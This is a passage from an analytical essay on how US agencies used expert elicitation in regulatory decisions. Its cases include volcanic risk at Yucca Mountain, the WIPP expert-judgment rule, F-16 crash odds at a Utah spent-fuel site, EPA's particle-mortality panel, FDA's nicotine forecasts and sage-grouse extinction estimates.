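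Counting every suspicious magnetic signal as a volcano would have raised the average by roughly 40%, to about 2.1 in 100 million, a small increase compared with the experts' uncertainty. Undetected volcanoes in the basin east of the mountain could have raised the average tenfold. DOE flew a more detailed survey and drilled some of the anomalies, which ruled out several suspected volcanoes. It also convened experts again.

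The *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) is dated September 2008, three months after DOE applied for its license, so the original application could not have relied on the finished update. One expert in it assumed that future volcanoes would be more likely to form in the Amargosa trough, a geological structure that includes Yucca Mountain, and called this a critical assumption. Twelve years after the first analysis, and after a lot of drilling, the estimated chance of a volcano at the site still depended on where an expert drew the boundary of the volcanic zone.

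After the politics changed, DOE moved to withdraw the application in March 2010, and the licensing board suspended the hearing in September 2011 with nearly 300 objections pending, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. A federal court ordered the NRC to resume its review in 2013. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014) found that DOE had shown the repository would meet the safety requirements after closure. NRC staff still advised against authorizing construction because of unmet requirements unrelated to volcanoes, including water rights, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*.

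The staff's finding is the closest thing to a verdict on the elicitation, and it came from the office that wrote the guidance. No board weighed it against testimony from Nevada's witnesses. The state had 218 accepted objections and was preparing more when the Trump administration tried to revive the project, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. One objection was that federal scientists had failed to consider volcanoes and earthquakes together, even though magma can rise along faults. The state's volcanism expert, Eugene Smith of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, had presented his work at two of the 1996 workshops as a specialist advising the panel, but he had no vote. If the hearing had continued, a board could have heard his criticism and would have been free to prefer his view to that of all ten experts.

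The Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects (2019) described a Yucca Mountain proceeding that the NRC had resumed with limited funds and without DOE's active participation. The proceeding therefore did not settle how much weight a well-run elicitation carries against a hostile expert.

### The binding rule at WIPP

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) stores waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt bed deep under New Mexico. DOE runs it and EPA certifies it, under EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996). One section, 40 CFR 194.26, governs expert judgment, and unlike NUREG-1563 it is law. Expert judgment may support an application only if it doesn't replace information that DOE could reasonably get from data collection or experiments. DOE must also satisfy the following conditions:

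- The panel has at least five experts, unless DOE documents why it couldn't find enough.
- At least two-thirds work outside DOE and its contractors. If DOE can show a shortage of independent experts, one-third is enough.
- Nobody on the panel belongs to the team that requests or will use the judgment, or supervises or reports to its users.
- DOE names the experts and their employers, and hands over the questions, background material, interview records and every opinion, including those it didn't use.
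- DOE uses the judgment for the purpose it described to the panel.
- The public has a reasonable chance to present its scientific views to the panel.

The Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) recounts how EPA applied the rule. In its original application, in October 1996, DOE reported no formal expert judgment in its safety calculations. EPA found 149 input values that DOE attributed to "professional judgment" without adequate explanation. The rule has no such category, so each value had to come from data, experiments or a formal elicitation.

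DOE improved its records, and EPA accepted 148 of the values, all except the size of the waste particles after centuries underground. Particle size matters because escaping gas can carry fine particles up a borehole more easily than coarse ones. EPA required an elicitation in a letter dated 25 April 1997. The panel met from 5 to 9 May, and the final report is dated 3 June, less than six weeks after the letter, whereas the volcano experts had taken 18 months.

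EPA observed the elicitation, audited the meetings, the experts' résumés and the background documents, and found that DOE had complied. It checked whether the panel was qualified and whether DOE had used the result as it said it would. These were checks on procedure, and a panel can pass them and still be wrong about the particles. The ten days' notice must also have left the public little time to prepare evidence for the experts.

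The other dispute was about warning markers. DOE asked EPA to assume that markers and similar measures would keep people from drilling into the repository for 700 years. EPA refused, partly because DOE had written a proposal and sent it to three peer reviewers instead of eliciting an estimate from at least five experts. NUREG-1563 also distinguishes peer review, in which reviewers judge an existing answer, from elicitation, in which experts produce one. DOE had run two earlier expert exercises, on future drilling and on markers, but neither panel had seen the marker design in the application, and EPA noted that their results were not directly relevant.

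The NRC's guidance, NUREG-1563, sets no minimum panel size, so having only three reviewers would not have been disqualifying. That flexibility is useful when only three people understand a subject, though the WIPP rule also allows an exception for this. The WIPP rule is stricter about who may serve, and it gives the public a role in the elicitation itself. An opponent can also sue EPA for ignoring its own regulation, whereas a departure from guidance is only a reason to ask for an explanation. But NUREG-1563 is much better on the parts of an elicitation that most affect the resulting probability. The WIPP rule doesn't require training or feedback, and it doesn't specify how to combine answers or treat outliers.

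The volcano panel would probably have met the WIPP rule's requirements on size and independence, since eight of its ten members came from universities, the Geological Survey or a private research institution. The requirement about purpose would have been harder to meet if DOE had extended the panel's 10,000-year estimate to a million years.

DOE conducted no further formal elicitations for WIPP between the 1998 certification and its 2014 application. The rule would have allowed more, since EPA (2010) says that experts may substitute for experiments when time, resources or physical conditions rule the experiments out. But the rule also made undocumented guesses harder to use, and in 148 of 149 cases DOE found it easier to show where the number had come from.

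## The chance that a fighter jet hits a nuclear fuel store

In 2002, opposing lawyers questioned three retired Air Force officers before a licensing board, which never happened to the volcano experts. The case arose partly because nobody knew when Yucca Mountain would open. Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of electric utilities, wanted an NRC license to keep spent fuel above ground in the meantime. It planned to put up to 4,000 concrete and steel casks on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about 50 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. The State of Utah opposed the plan, partly because F-16 fighter jets fly down Skull Valley thousands of times a year on their way from Hill Air Force Base to a training range, and one might crash into the casks.

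An applicant doesn't have to design for accidents whose probability is below a set limit. In a 2001 ruling in this case, the NRC's commissioners set the limit for such a store at one in a million per year, ten times the limit for a power plant, because they expected an accident at the store to do less harm. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision (Regarding "Credible Accidents")* (2003) explains in more than 200 pages why a lawyer and two technical judges decided that the company hadn't shown the risk to be below that limit.

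### A formula with a fifth factor

The NRC's standard formula for the yearly chance of a crash into a site is

P = C × N × A / w

where C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N the number of flights per year, A the target area in square miles and w the width of the airway in miles. The company put the area at 0.1337 square miles and the width at 10 miles. Dividing one by the other gives about 70 feet, which is the average stretch of each flight in which a crash would hit the site, if pilots spread themselves evenly across the valley. With 5,870 flights a year and 2.736 crashes per 100 million miles, P comes to 2.15 in a million, more than twice the limit.

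The company therefore multiplied P by a fifth factor, R, for the share of crashes that the pilot would not steer away from the casks:

R = 1 − (R₁ × R₂)

R₁ is the share of crashes in which the pilot keeps control, and R₂ is the share of those in which the pilot then avoids the site. The officers put R₁ at 90% and R₂ at 95%, so R was 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, and the yearly chance fell to 0.31 in a million.

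Utah argued that the formula allowed only four factors. An NRC engineer who had reviewed such hazards for 30 years testified that nobody had ever brought him a significant departure from it. The judges held that the formula was only staff guidance, and that the company could add a fifth factor if it proved the factor's value. They also accepted all three officers as experts, and the license now depended on whether the estimates of 90% and 95% were right.

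Of the three officers, James Cole had been the Air Force's chief of safety, Wayne Jefferson had run a bomber wing and did the calculations, and Ronald Fly had commanded the F-16 wing at Hill and flown through the valley. To arrive at the 90%, each officer read the Air Force's reports on 121 F-16s destroyed between 1989 and 1998, and then they met to settle their differences. They decided that 61 of the accidents could have happened in Skull Valley and that the pilot had kept control in 58 of those, or 95%. They lowered this to 90% to be safe.

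The officers chose the 95% for R₂ before reading any of the reports and without calculating anything. They reasoned mostly that a pilot whose engine fails in the valley would usually have a minute or more before ejecting, that the weather there is mostly clear, that a turn of about four degrees would be enough to miss the site, and that Air Force training tells pilots to steer away from populated areas. They thought they could have justified 100%.

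### How the two numbers held up

Utah's main witness was Hugh Horstman, a retired lieutenant colonel who had been deputy commander of the operations group at Hill. He objected that the officers had wrongly left out accidents such as bird strikes and midair collisions. Utah also argued that in five of the remaining crashes the aircraft was out of control when the pilot ejected, and that in 11 it was on fire. The judges went through the disputed reports one at a time and accepted the 90%, "albeit just barely." It helped the officers that they had rounded down to that figure, which left room for about three mistakes.

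R₁ also depended on judgment, because someone had to decide which accidents could have happened in Skull Valley. But Utah could name a report and say what was wrong with its classification, and the judges could read the report.

The officers had much less to look up for R₂. They first offered 15 accident reports as examples of pilots avoiding things on the ground. Judge Peter Lam pointed out that 15 out of 126 reports is 12%, not 95%. This was a little unfair, since most reports don't mention the subject and many of the crashes happened over empty land. The officers then reviewed all 59 crashes that they now considered relevant. In 17, the pilot took specific action to avoid something, and in 29, the pilot turned toward an airfield or otherwise seemed to know where to go. The other 13 reports mentioned no harm on the ground. The officers said that no pilot in the 59 crashes had failed to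 try to avoid a populated area or a building.

Horstman reviewed essentially the same crashes and found no case in which a pilot had picked out a specific site from the minimum ejection altitude of 2,000 feet and turned away from it. The officers had counted no failures only because they treated an attempt to avoid a site as a success. In one of the crashes, in July 1996, the pilot had turned toward what looked like a less congested area, and the jet destroyed two houses and killed a child.

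Even 17 clear successes out of 17 would be weak evidence that pilots avoid the site 95% of the time. If they avoided it only 90% of the time, 17 successes in a row would still happen about one time in six.

None of the officers had ever ejected from an aircraft, and the two generals had never flown an F-16. Witnesses on both sides were repeating what other pilots had told them about ejecting, so the judges asked to hear from pilots who had done it. The company's best evidence was that Colonel Michael Cosby had turned his jet 180 degrees to miss an apartment complex, but he also said he had spent too long trying to restart the engine. Colonel Frank Bernard had concentrated on his engine until he was 170 feet from the ground, and the Air Force had made his cockpit recording into a training video about ejecting too late.

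The judges found the video compelling. They also relied on a 1996 Air Force safety message reporting that 73% of ejections in the previous six months were below the minimum altitude. In response to the video, the company pointed out that Bernard's engine had failed during low-level combat training, and that he agreed a pilot in control over Skull Valley could easily steer away. In response to the message, it pointed out that some pilots had earned commendations for ejecting late to avoid hitting something on the ground.

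The judges' weakest evidence was their own list of 40 reports in which a pilot's error had caused or might have caused the accident. Most of these errors had nothing to do with steering an aircraft that was about to crash. One pilot, for example, lost control while using a bag for urinating in flight. Accident reports are bound to contain many errors, because they are written only about flights that went wrong.

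Still, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board was right that the company hadn't proved the 95% figure. It called the officers' method, in effect, "a vote of the experts" and gave R₂ no credit in the calculation.

### Where 95% became 85%

The judges accepted the company's crash rate but used Utah's figure of 7,040 flights a year. They also narrowed the airway to six miles, since pilots keep away from the mountains on one side and restricted airspace on the other. This gave a crash probability of 4.29 in a million per year, without any credit for pilots steering away from the site. The table shows how this probability changes with R₂ when R₁ is 90%.

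| R₂: chance that a pilot in control avoids the casks | R | Yearly chance of a crash, in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No credit | 1 | 4.29 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.36 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.20 |
| 85% | 0.235 | 1.01 |
| 95% | 0.145 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 0.47 |

The company would have won with 95%, even on the judges' less favorable inputs, and narrowly lost with 85%. If the judges' estimate for bombs that a pilot in trouble might drop on the site (0.21 in a million) counts toward the same limit, the break-even point is about 91%. The license therefore depended on whether the right figure was "almost always" or "about nine times in ten," which the accident reports could not establish.

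The NRC's staff, who supported the company, had tested how much R₂ mattered. When they raised the chance that a pilot would fail to avoid the site from 1% to 20%, the crash probability rose by a factor of only 2.5, which they called "not highly sensitive." The judges replied that a "20-fold" range of failure was only a range of 80% to 99% for success. A bigger problem is that, with the judges' inputs, the same change raises the crash probability from 0.47 to 1.20 in a million, which crosses the limit.

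As an estimate, giving no credit for pilots avoiding the site was harsh. The judges accepted that pilots would generally do what they could to avoid it, and a British study had suggested that they might succeed about half the time, though the judges thought the study too crude to use. But the company had the burden of proof, and even a 50% credit would have left the risk at more than twice the limit.

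The staff also argued that "one in a million" was only an order-of-magnitude guide and that 5 in a million would pass. The judges rejected this, noting that Utah could then use the same reasoning to argue that a result slightly below one in a million should fail.

### What the officers should have settled first

The lawyers and judges spent days on questions that an organizer could have asked the officers before they chose a number, such as whether "avoid" meant that the pilot tried to miss the site or that the jet actually missed it. It was also unclear whether R₁ or R₂ should account for the time available. The officers had defined R₁ as the share of crashes in which the pilot had both control and enough time to steer. Utah then attacked R₂ by arguing that pilots run out of time while trying to restart the engine. The judges accepted 90% for R₁ and counted the shortage of time against R₂.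 This makes sense if R₁ covers the time a pilot has and R₂ covers how the pilot uses it, but nobody had made that distinction in advance.

It was also unclear whether pilots would try to avoid the casks. Under the F-16 manual, pilots should steer away from "populated areas" if time permits, and a field of concrete casks isn't obviously populated. Horstman suggested that a pilot who read the manual strictly might not avoid the Hoover Dam. The judges assumed in the company's favor that pilots would treat the casks as a populated area.

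The officers also weakened their evidence by giving the number before they studied the reports, the reverse of O'Hagan's sequence. This let Utah argue that they had gone looking for support for their number. The judges thought the method might be "unconsciously designed to produce just what it did produce," though they did not doubt the officers' sincerity.

The panel was too narrow. Three senior officers who were proud of their pilots were a natural choice to explain Air Force training, but the judges saw the question as one of human performance under extreme stress. No one on the panel specialized in that or had ever ejected from an aircraft. Under the NRC's later elicitation guidance, the organizers would have been expected to look for such gaps before anyone gave an opinion.

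The officers also agreed on a single figure for R₂, with no range and no record of what each would have said alone. If a facilitator had asked each of them for the lowest value they found plausible, and one had said 80%, the company would have learned before the hearing that its case could fail on R₂. It could then have started work on the strength of the casks much earlier. But a better procedure wouldn't necessarily have supported the 95% figure. A panel that included Bernard and a psychologist might have arrived at a well-documented 85%, and the company would have lost with that figure too.

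### The second hearing

After the 2003 ruling, as the NRC explained at the time, the company could either persuade the Air Force to change its flights, which looked unlikely, or show that the casks could survive a crash. It chose the second option. The hearing took 16 days in 2004 and was closed to the public because the details might have helped terrorists.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005) gives the public version of the result. Each cask had more than two feet of concrete between steel shells, around a half-inch stainless steel canister that held the fuel. Tests and computer simulations identified a speed and angle of impact below which a crash would not damage the canister. Reports of earlier F-16 crashes in conditions like those of Skull Valley showed a little over an 80% chance that a crash would fall below that speed and angle. The chance of a breach was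 therefore less than 20% of 4.29 in a million, or about 0.86 in a million per year. A figure of about 77%, instead of 80%, would have been enough for the company to get under the limit.

The two judges in the majority admitted that this passed only marginally. They were reassured by four things they had left out of the calculation, including that a jet might hit a cask off-center or lose force by skidding, and that a pilot might steer away. They now gave this last possibility some credit, "albeit much smaller", which seems a fair view of the evidence. But a credit of unstated size is much harder for Utah to challenge than the 95% figure was.

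Lam, who had asked about the 15 reports, dissented because he thought too many areas of the case remained in doubt. The Board essentially denied Utah's motion for reconsideration in May 2005 (NRC, 2005). The commissioners then voted 3 to 1 to reject the state's final appeals and authorize the license, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

Utah argued before the D.C. Circuit that a risk so close to one in a million should count as over the limit, the reverse of the staff's earlier argument. In September 2006, seven months after the NRC issued the license, the Department of the Interior refused to approve the lease of the reservation land and a right of way for transporting the fuel. In 2007 the court held that the dispute wasn't ripe, so it never decided on Utah's argument. A federal judge threw out Interior's refusals in 2010, but the company abandoned the project in 2012 without building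 anything.

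## Deaths from fine particles and forecasts of smoking in federal cost-benefit analysis

In 2006 twelve scientists gave EPA probability judgments about how many people fine particles kill. Fine particles are bits of soot, sulfate and other matter less than 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Many come from burning fuel. Utah's lawyers had cross-examined the Air Force officers, but nobody cross-examined these scientists, and EPA never disclosed which scientist had given which judgment.

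White House orders have required agencies since 1981 to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. In EPA's big analyses of the Clean Air Act, avoided early deaths made up 85 to 95% of the benefits that the agency could express in dollars. The evidence linking fine particles to early deaths came mainly from two long studies, one of about 8,000 adults in six American cities and the other of about 500,000 volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society. Both found higher death rates where the air was dirtier. Because researchers can't randomly assign people to breathe dirty air for 20 years, estimating how much of the difference the particles cause is partly a matter of judgment.

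### Twelve scientists and one microgram

The National Research Council had advised EPA in 2002 to describe this uncertainty better, if necessary by eliciting expert judgment. EPA first elicited judgments from five experts, but reviewers complained that the panel was too small. Industrial Economics, a consulting firm, then ran a larger study and described it in *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006).

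To keep EPA from picking the panel, the firm asked 32 of the field's most published authors for nominations. It planned on nine experts, partly because a federal paperwork law requires White House clearance to collect information from more than nine people. Nearly all nine were epidemiologists, so the firm added three people from a second list that leaned toward toxicology and medicine.

Eight of the twelve panel members had been on the list of nominators, though nobody could nominate themselves. They also included Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, who had led the two long studies. Under the earthquake guidelines Dockery and Pope would have been proponents, but here they judged how far to trust their own work. Leaving them out, however, would have excluded two of the people who knew the data best.

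Each interview took about eight hours. The expert first went through the evidence, including evidence for the opposite view, and ranked possible sources of error written on cards. The main question was by what percentage adult deaths would fall if the average level of fine particles across the country fell permanently by one microgram per cubic meter. The expert gave a range of percentiles, and software turned them into deaths per year, which the expert could compare with deaths from smoking.

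The experts' median estimates of the reduction in adult deaths ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%, which would mean 350 to 800 fewer deaths a year in a state with 50,000 adult deaths a year. Ten experts put the probability that the particles cause early deaths at 90% or more. The other two put it at 70% and 35%.

Those two probabilities make a big difference to any summary. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 35% chance that the link is causal and that, if it is, the effect is 1%. The expert's average estimate is 0.35%, or 175 deaths in the same state. The median is zero, because the expert sees a 65% chance of no effect. Seven experts kept their doubts about causation separate from their estimates and five included them, so the twelve distributions aren't directly comparable.

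Most of the experts gave wider ranges than the statistical margins of error in the published studies, which was the exercise's main contribution. Those margins account for chance but not for the possibility that researchers measured people's exposure badly. The exercise's weakness was that the firm asked no test questions with known answers, so it had no evidence about whose probabilities deserved more trust. The firm doubted that it could write questions equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists.

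### Why EPA published twelve answers

The firm reported each expert's distribution under a letter from A to L and didn't combine them. Peer reviewers of the pilot had disagreed about combining distributions, and one had warned that it could produce a result none of the experts would endorse. The firm also noted that it had chosen the panel to cover the range of respectable opinion, so equal weights could give a rare view too much influence.

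EPA ran each expert's answers through its analysis of the 2006 air quality standard. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) presents the results alongside estimates taken directly from the two long studies.

| Source of the estimate | Deaths avoided in 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest expert | 1,200 |
| American Cancer Society study | 2,500 |
| Six-city study | 5,700 |
| Median of the twelve experts | 7,200 |
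| Highest expert | 12,700 |

Eleven of the twelve experts estimated a larger effect than the Cancer Society study, which EPA was using for its primary estimate. Many of them thought the study understated the effect, for example because it had measured exposure too crudely. A reader who saw only the primary estimate would not have known that almost the whole panel put the effect higher.

Pooling the experts' answers would have been fairly harmless here because they differed by a factor of about ten, rather than by factors of a thousand. In a simplified calculation, no single expert moved the combined result by more than 8%, whereas one outlier in an earthquake study could account for nearly all of the mean.

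None of these figures could legally affect the standard, because the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality limits. The experts' numbers went into a document for the White House and the public. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported in 2006 that EPA considered the estimates in its draft analysis too uncertain for the executive summary.

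### When EPA's staff thought elicitation was worth doing

The white paper came from a task force of EPA staff and isn't official policy. The group called elicitation a "powerful and legitimate tool" and noted that the agency had been using it since the late 1970s, including to estimate the effect of lead on children's IQ. EPA had used it to improve its estimates of risks and benefits but had not based a regulatory decision directly on an elicitation.

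Like the NRC, the task force advised against elicitation where research could supply the answer in time. It said elicitation works best on technical questions where evidence exists but scientists interpret it differently. It works badly if the dispute is really political, if the people affected won't accept the result, or if experts have too little evidence to reason from. A rigorous elicitation may take several years, and EPA's elicitations had cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

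As a compromise on anonymity, the task force proposed that EPA name the experts but be allowed to keep their individual answers confidential, as long as it maintains a record for auditors and peer reviewers. It advised those reviewers to check how the organizers ran the elicitation and not to second-guess the probabilities. This is sensible advice for peer review, but an opponent will also want to attack the probabilities.

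The task force also raised the question of reusing elicited judgments. Krutilla, Good and Graham (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Cost-Effectiveness of Federal Air Quality Regulations*, applied the 2006 judgments to nine other EPA air rules. That use is close to the original purpose, but the judgments were nine years old when the study was published, and the task force had described an elicitation as a snapshot of what experts know at the time.

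### How many smokers would quit

For nicotine, expert judgment is an input to the main forecast. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limiting nicotine in cigarettes and some other burned tobacco products to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, a small fraction of what ordinary cigarettes contain. No country has imposed such a limit. New Zealand passed a law to do so but repealed it in 2024, before the limit took effect.

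The statute requires FDA to forecast smoking behavior when it sets a tobacco standard. The agency must find that the standard is appropriate for protecting public health, and in doing so it must consider whether smokers will become more likely to quit and other people less likely to start. FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) describes a population model that combines empirical evidence with expert opinion, which the agency collected through formal elicitations in 2015 and 2018.

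The model projects that the limit would have these effects:

- 12.9 million more smokers would quit within a year, and 19.5 million within five years
- 48 million young people who would have taken up smoking by 2100 would not
- 1.8 million fewer people would die from tobacco by 2060, and 4.3 million fewer by 2100

The first figure is 46% of the roughly 28 million American adults who smoke. "Quit" includes switching completely to products such as e-cigarettes. Consultant360 (2025), a medical news site, reports that the FDA valued the benefits at more than $1.1 trillion a year over the first 40 years.

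Randomized trials have given smokers low-nicotine cigarettes, but the participants could still buy ordinary ones. The experts therefore had to extrapolate to a country where nobody could buy ordinary cigarettes legally. Smoking there would depend on the size of the black market and the appeal of vaping as well as on the effects of nicotine, and an expert on addiction may know little about smuggling.

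In March 2018, FDA scientists used the first elicitation to project 5 million additional quitters within a year and more than 8 million deaths averted by 2100. The 2025 proposal has more than twice as many early quitters and about half as many deaths averted. The two projections start from different years and smoking rates, so the difference doesn't show that either is wrong. But a forecast this sensitive to its inputs should come with a clear explanation of which ones changed.

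Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule* reported that major tobacco companies opposed the proposal. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small firms, also objected. Its *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA's Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025) pointed to FDA's own prediction that small tobacco farms and manufacturers would have to shut down production or move into other work. That objection concerns costs, while the most obvious criticism of the benefit estimates is that the expert answers are old and the vaping market has changed a great deal since 2018.

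FDA seems to have anticipated this. It said in the proposal that a third elicitation was under way and promised to publish the results for comment. The comment period for the proposal closed on 15 September 2025. FR Tracker's *Docket No. FDA-2024-N-5471* lists the January 2025 proposal as the docket's only Federal Register document, with no final rule and no notice inviting comment on new expert answers.

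### What a reviewing court would ask

If FDA finished the rule and the tobacco companies sued, the elicitation would already be in the record, and a court applying arbitrary-and-capricious review would ask whether FDA had explained its reliance on it. FDA would probably have the most trouble explaining why the experts' answers still held after so many years.

FDA's rule would be vulnerable in court if the agency switched to the third elicitation without first making it public. Since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit has required agencies to disclose the critical data behind a rule in time for public comment.

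The D.C. Circuit said in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012) that when an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis, a serious flaw in it can make the rule unreasonable. Courts also won't uphold a rule based on an analysis the agency didn't rely on. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), EPA had estimated that limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits it could put in dollars at $4 million to $6 million from reducing the toxic emissions themselves, and at $37 billion to $90 billion when it included side effects, mostly fewer deaths from fine particles. The Supreme Court refused to consider the larger figure because EPA had not considered cost when it decided to regulate.

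An agency's forecast can also help its opponents in court. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down graphic warnings on cigarette packs, partly because FDA's own analysis predicted that they would cut the smoking rate by only 0.088%. The case concerned free speech, so the government had to prove more than it would to defend a nicotine limit.

### The withdrawal of particle benefits

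On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science." It directs agencies to document uncertainties, including how they carry through a model, and to publish the data and analysis behind influential findings. Agencies must also not rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless those scenarios are legally required or otherwise relevant. A carefully documented expert elicitation fits the requirement to document uncertainties well, but keeping the experts' individual answers anonymous fits poorly with the requirement for transparency.

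An earlier Trump order, from January 2025, reinstated the White House's 2003 instructions for cost-benefit analysis. Those instructions recommend eliciting expert judgment to fill gaps and require a formal uncertainty analysis for rules with annual effects above $1 billion.

In an economic analysis for a gas turbine rule, published on 12 January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The agency said its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision," especially now that pollution has fallen (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). It plans to resume once its models meet "rigorous" standards. Administrator Lee Zeldin said EPA would still consider lives saved, but Health Policy Watch's *Monetary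 Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* found no analysis of health benefits in the turbine rule.

EPA's concern about low concentrations has some support. One of the 2006 experts was 99% sure of a causal link at 18 micrograms per cubic meter but only 75% sure at 7. By that expert's judgment, the estimate at the lower concentration should be reduced by about a quarter. Only one of the twelve experts included a threshold below which particles do no harm.

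The complaint about precision also supports publishing ranges, as EPA did in 2006, rather than leaving the benefits out. A benefit without a dollar value usually counts as zero when someone compares a rule's total costs with its total benefits. Even the lowest of the twelve experts' estimates implied 1,200 deaths avoided in a year, worth $12 billion at $10 million per death, which is roughly the value federal agencies have used.

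The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar omission in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008). The highway agency had given no dollar value to cuts in carbon emissions when it set fuel economy standards for light trucks, because estimates varied widely. The court said the value was "certainly not zero." EPA could reply that it has paused its estimates only until it has better models. But EPA would have to give good reasons for abandoning its earlier findings, since the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency needs a more detailed explanation when its new policy rests on findings that contradict those behind its old one.

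## Extinction estimates for the sage-grouse

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *12-Month Finding for Petitions To List the Greater Sage-Grouse* (2005) leaves out its expert panel's most important figures, although they bore directly on the legal test the agency had to apply. In 2007 a federal judge in Idaho sent the decision back to the agency. EPA, by contrast, published all twelve experts' answers about fine particles, even though those answers could not legally affect the air quality standard.

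The greater sage-grouse lives in eleven western states and two Canadian provinces, and in winter it eats almost nothing but sagebrush. Its population may have been 1.1 million in 1805. By the early 2000s, estimates ranged from 100,000 to 500,000, and three petitions asked the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to protect the species under the Endangered Species Act.

The Act protects endangered and threatened species. An endangered species is "in danger of extinction" in all or a significant portion of its range, and a threatened species is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The Service must decide whether a species qualifies based solely on the best scientific and commercial data available, so it can't consider the cost to ranchers or drillers. The Act doesn't specify what probability of extinction counts as "danger" or how many years the foreseeable future covers.

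### Seven experts with 100 points each

In 2004 the Service asked seven outside specialists in sage-grouse, sagebrush and rangeland for a quantitative projection of the bird's extinction risk, because it knew of none. They met for two days with a facilitator, agreed on the 19 most important threats, ranked them anonymously, discussed the rankings and ranked them again. Invasive plants came first, followed by infrastructure and wildfire.

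Each expert then spread 100 points over seven periods, according to how likely the bird was to go extinct in each. The first five periods were 20 years each and covered the next century, and the last two were 101 to 200 years and more than 200 years. An expert who put a total of 30 points on the first five periods was giving a 30% chance of extinction within 100 years. The sheet had no box for "never," so an expert who thought the bird would survive indefinitely had to choose "more than 200 years."

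The panel scored three times: after a briefing, after seeing and discussing each other's anonymous scores, and after a presentation on conservation projects that the Service considered reasonably certain to work. In the second round, 250 of the 700 points (36%) went to extinction within the next 100 years. In the third, only one expert changed a score, and the share dropped to 28%, so that expert must have moved about 55 points out of the 100-year period.

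The experts also scored the eastern and western parts of the range separately. In the second round they gave a 52% chance that the bird would disappear from the east within 100 years and a 40% chance for the west. The bird goes extinct only if it disappears from both, so the chance that it disappears from at least one is

52% + 40% − 36% = 56%

After watching the experts' discussion, seven senior Service biologists and managers met without them and spread points over the possible legal outcomes. On average they gave 74 points to "not warranted," 26 to "threatened" and none to "endangered." They agreed that the foreseeable future was about 30 to 100 years, a range so wide that the experts' figures could be read in almost any way. No expert had put any points on extinction within the next 40 years, so the estimated chance of extinction was zero at 30 years and 28% or 36% at 100.

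In January 2005 the Service declined to list the sage-grouse. Its published finding gave the managers' average vote, but not the experts'. For the experts, it gave only the period in which each thought extinction most likely, which for five of the seven was at least 100 years away. An expert who chose such a period could still have seen a 40% chance of extinction sooner.

### Why the judge sent it back

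Western Watersheds Project, a conservation group, sued. Despite its title, *Western Watersheds Project v. United States Forest Service* (2007), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, reviews the Fish and Wildlife Service's decision. Judge B. Lynn Winmill reasoned that the "best science" in the case was the panel's, because the managers weren't sage-grouse experts. He wrote that it was "locked out of the room" when the agency most needed it. The panel had written no report, and the Service had made no transcript of the two days, so the record held the experts' scores and rankings but not their reasons. Winmill had no way to check whether the managers remembered the discussion correctly.

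He also objected that the Service had ignored the percentages. Its working definition of "likely" was at least 50%, and it took "in danger of" extinction to mean a risk high enough to call for immediate action. On those definitions, the sage-grouse was threatened if it had at least a 50% chance of reaching that level of danger within 100 years. The experts' 36% was the chance that it would be extinct by then. Winmill thought this was close enough to the threshold to need a full discussion.

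A short calculation supports him. A bird that goes extinct has almost certainly been in danger first, so the chance that the sage-grouse gets into serious danger within the century must be higher than its 36% chance of extinction. If 72% of the futures in which it gets into danger end in extinction before the century is over, the chance of danger is 0.36 ÷ 0.72, or 50%. If fewer do, the chance is higher and the bird qualifies as threatened. With the third round's extinction estimate of 28%, the cutoff falls from 72% to 56%. The Service had asked its experts about extinction but not about danger, so nobody knew whether the chance of danger was above 50%.

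Winmill pointed out that the Service had previously used a much lower threshold, a 20% chance of extinction within 100 years, for the Queen Charlotte goshawk and the Alexander Archipelago wolf. That threshold didn't bind the Service here, but a 36% estimate at least needed explanation. The 52% estimate for the eastern range also needed explanation, since the Service had reported a "consensus" that no significant portion of the range faced greater threats than the whole.

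His complaint about which round to count is valid, even though organizers normally use the last round, when the experts have heard everything. Three of the seven experts put most of their points within the century in the second round, but only two did in the last. The change came after the presentation on conservation projects, and the Service had said elsewhere in its finding that it hadn't evaluated whether those projects reduced the threats. It therefore couldn't rely on a score that depended on them.

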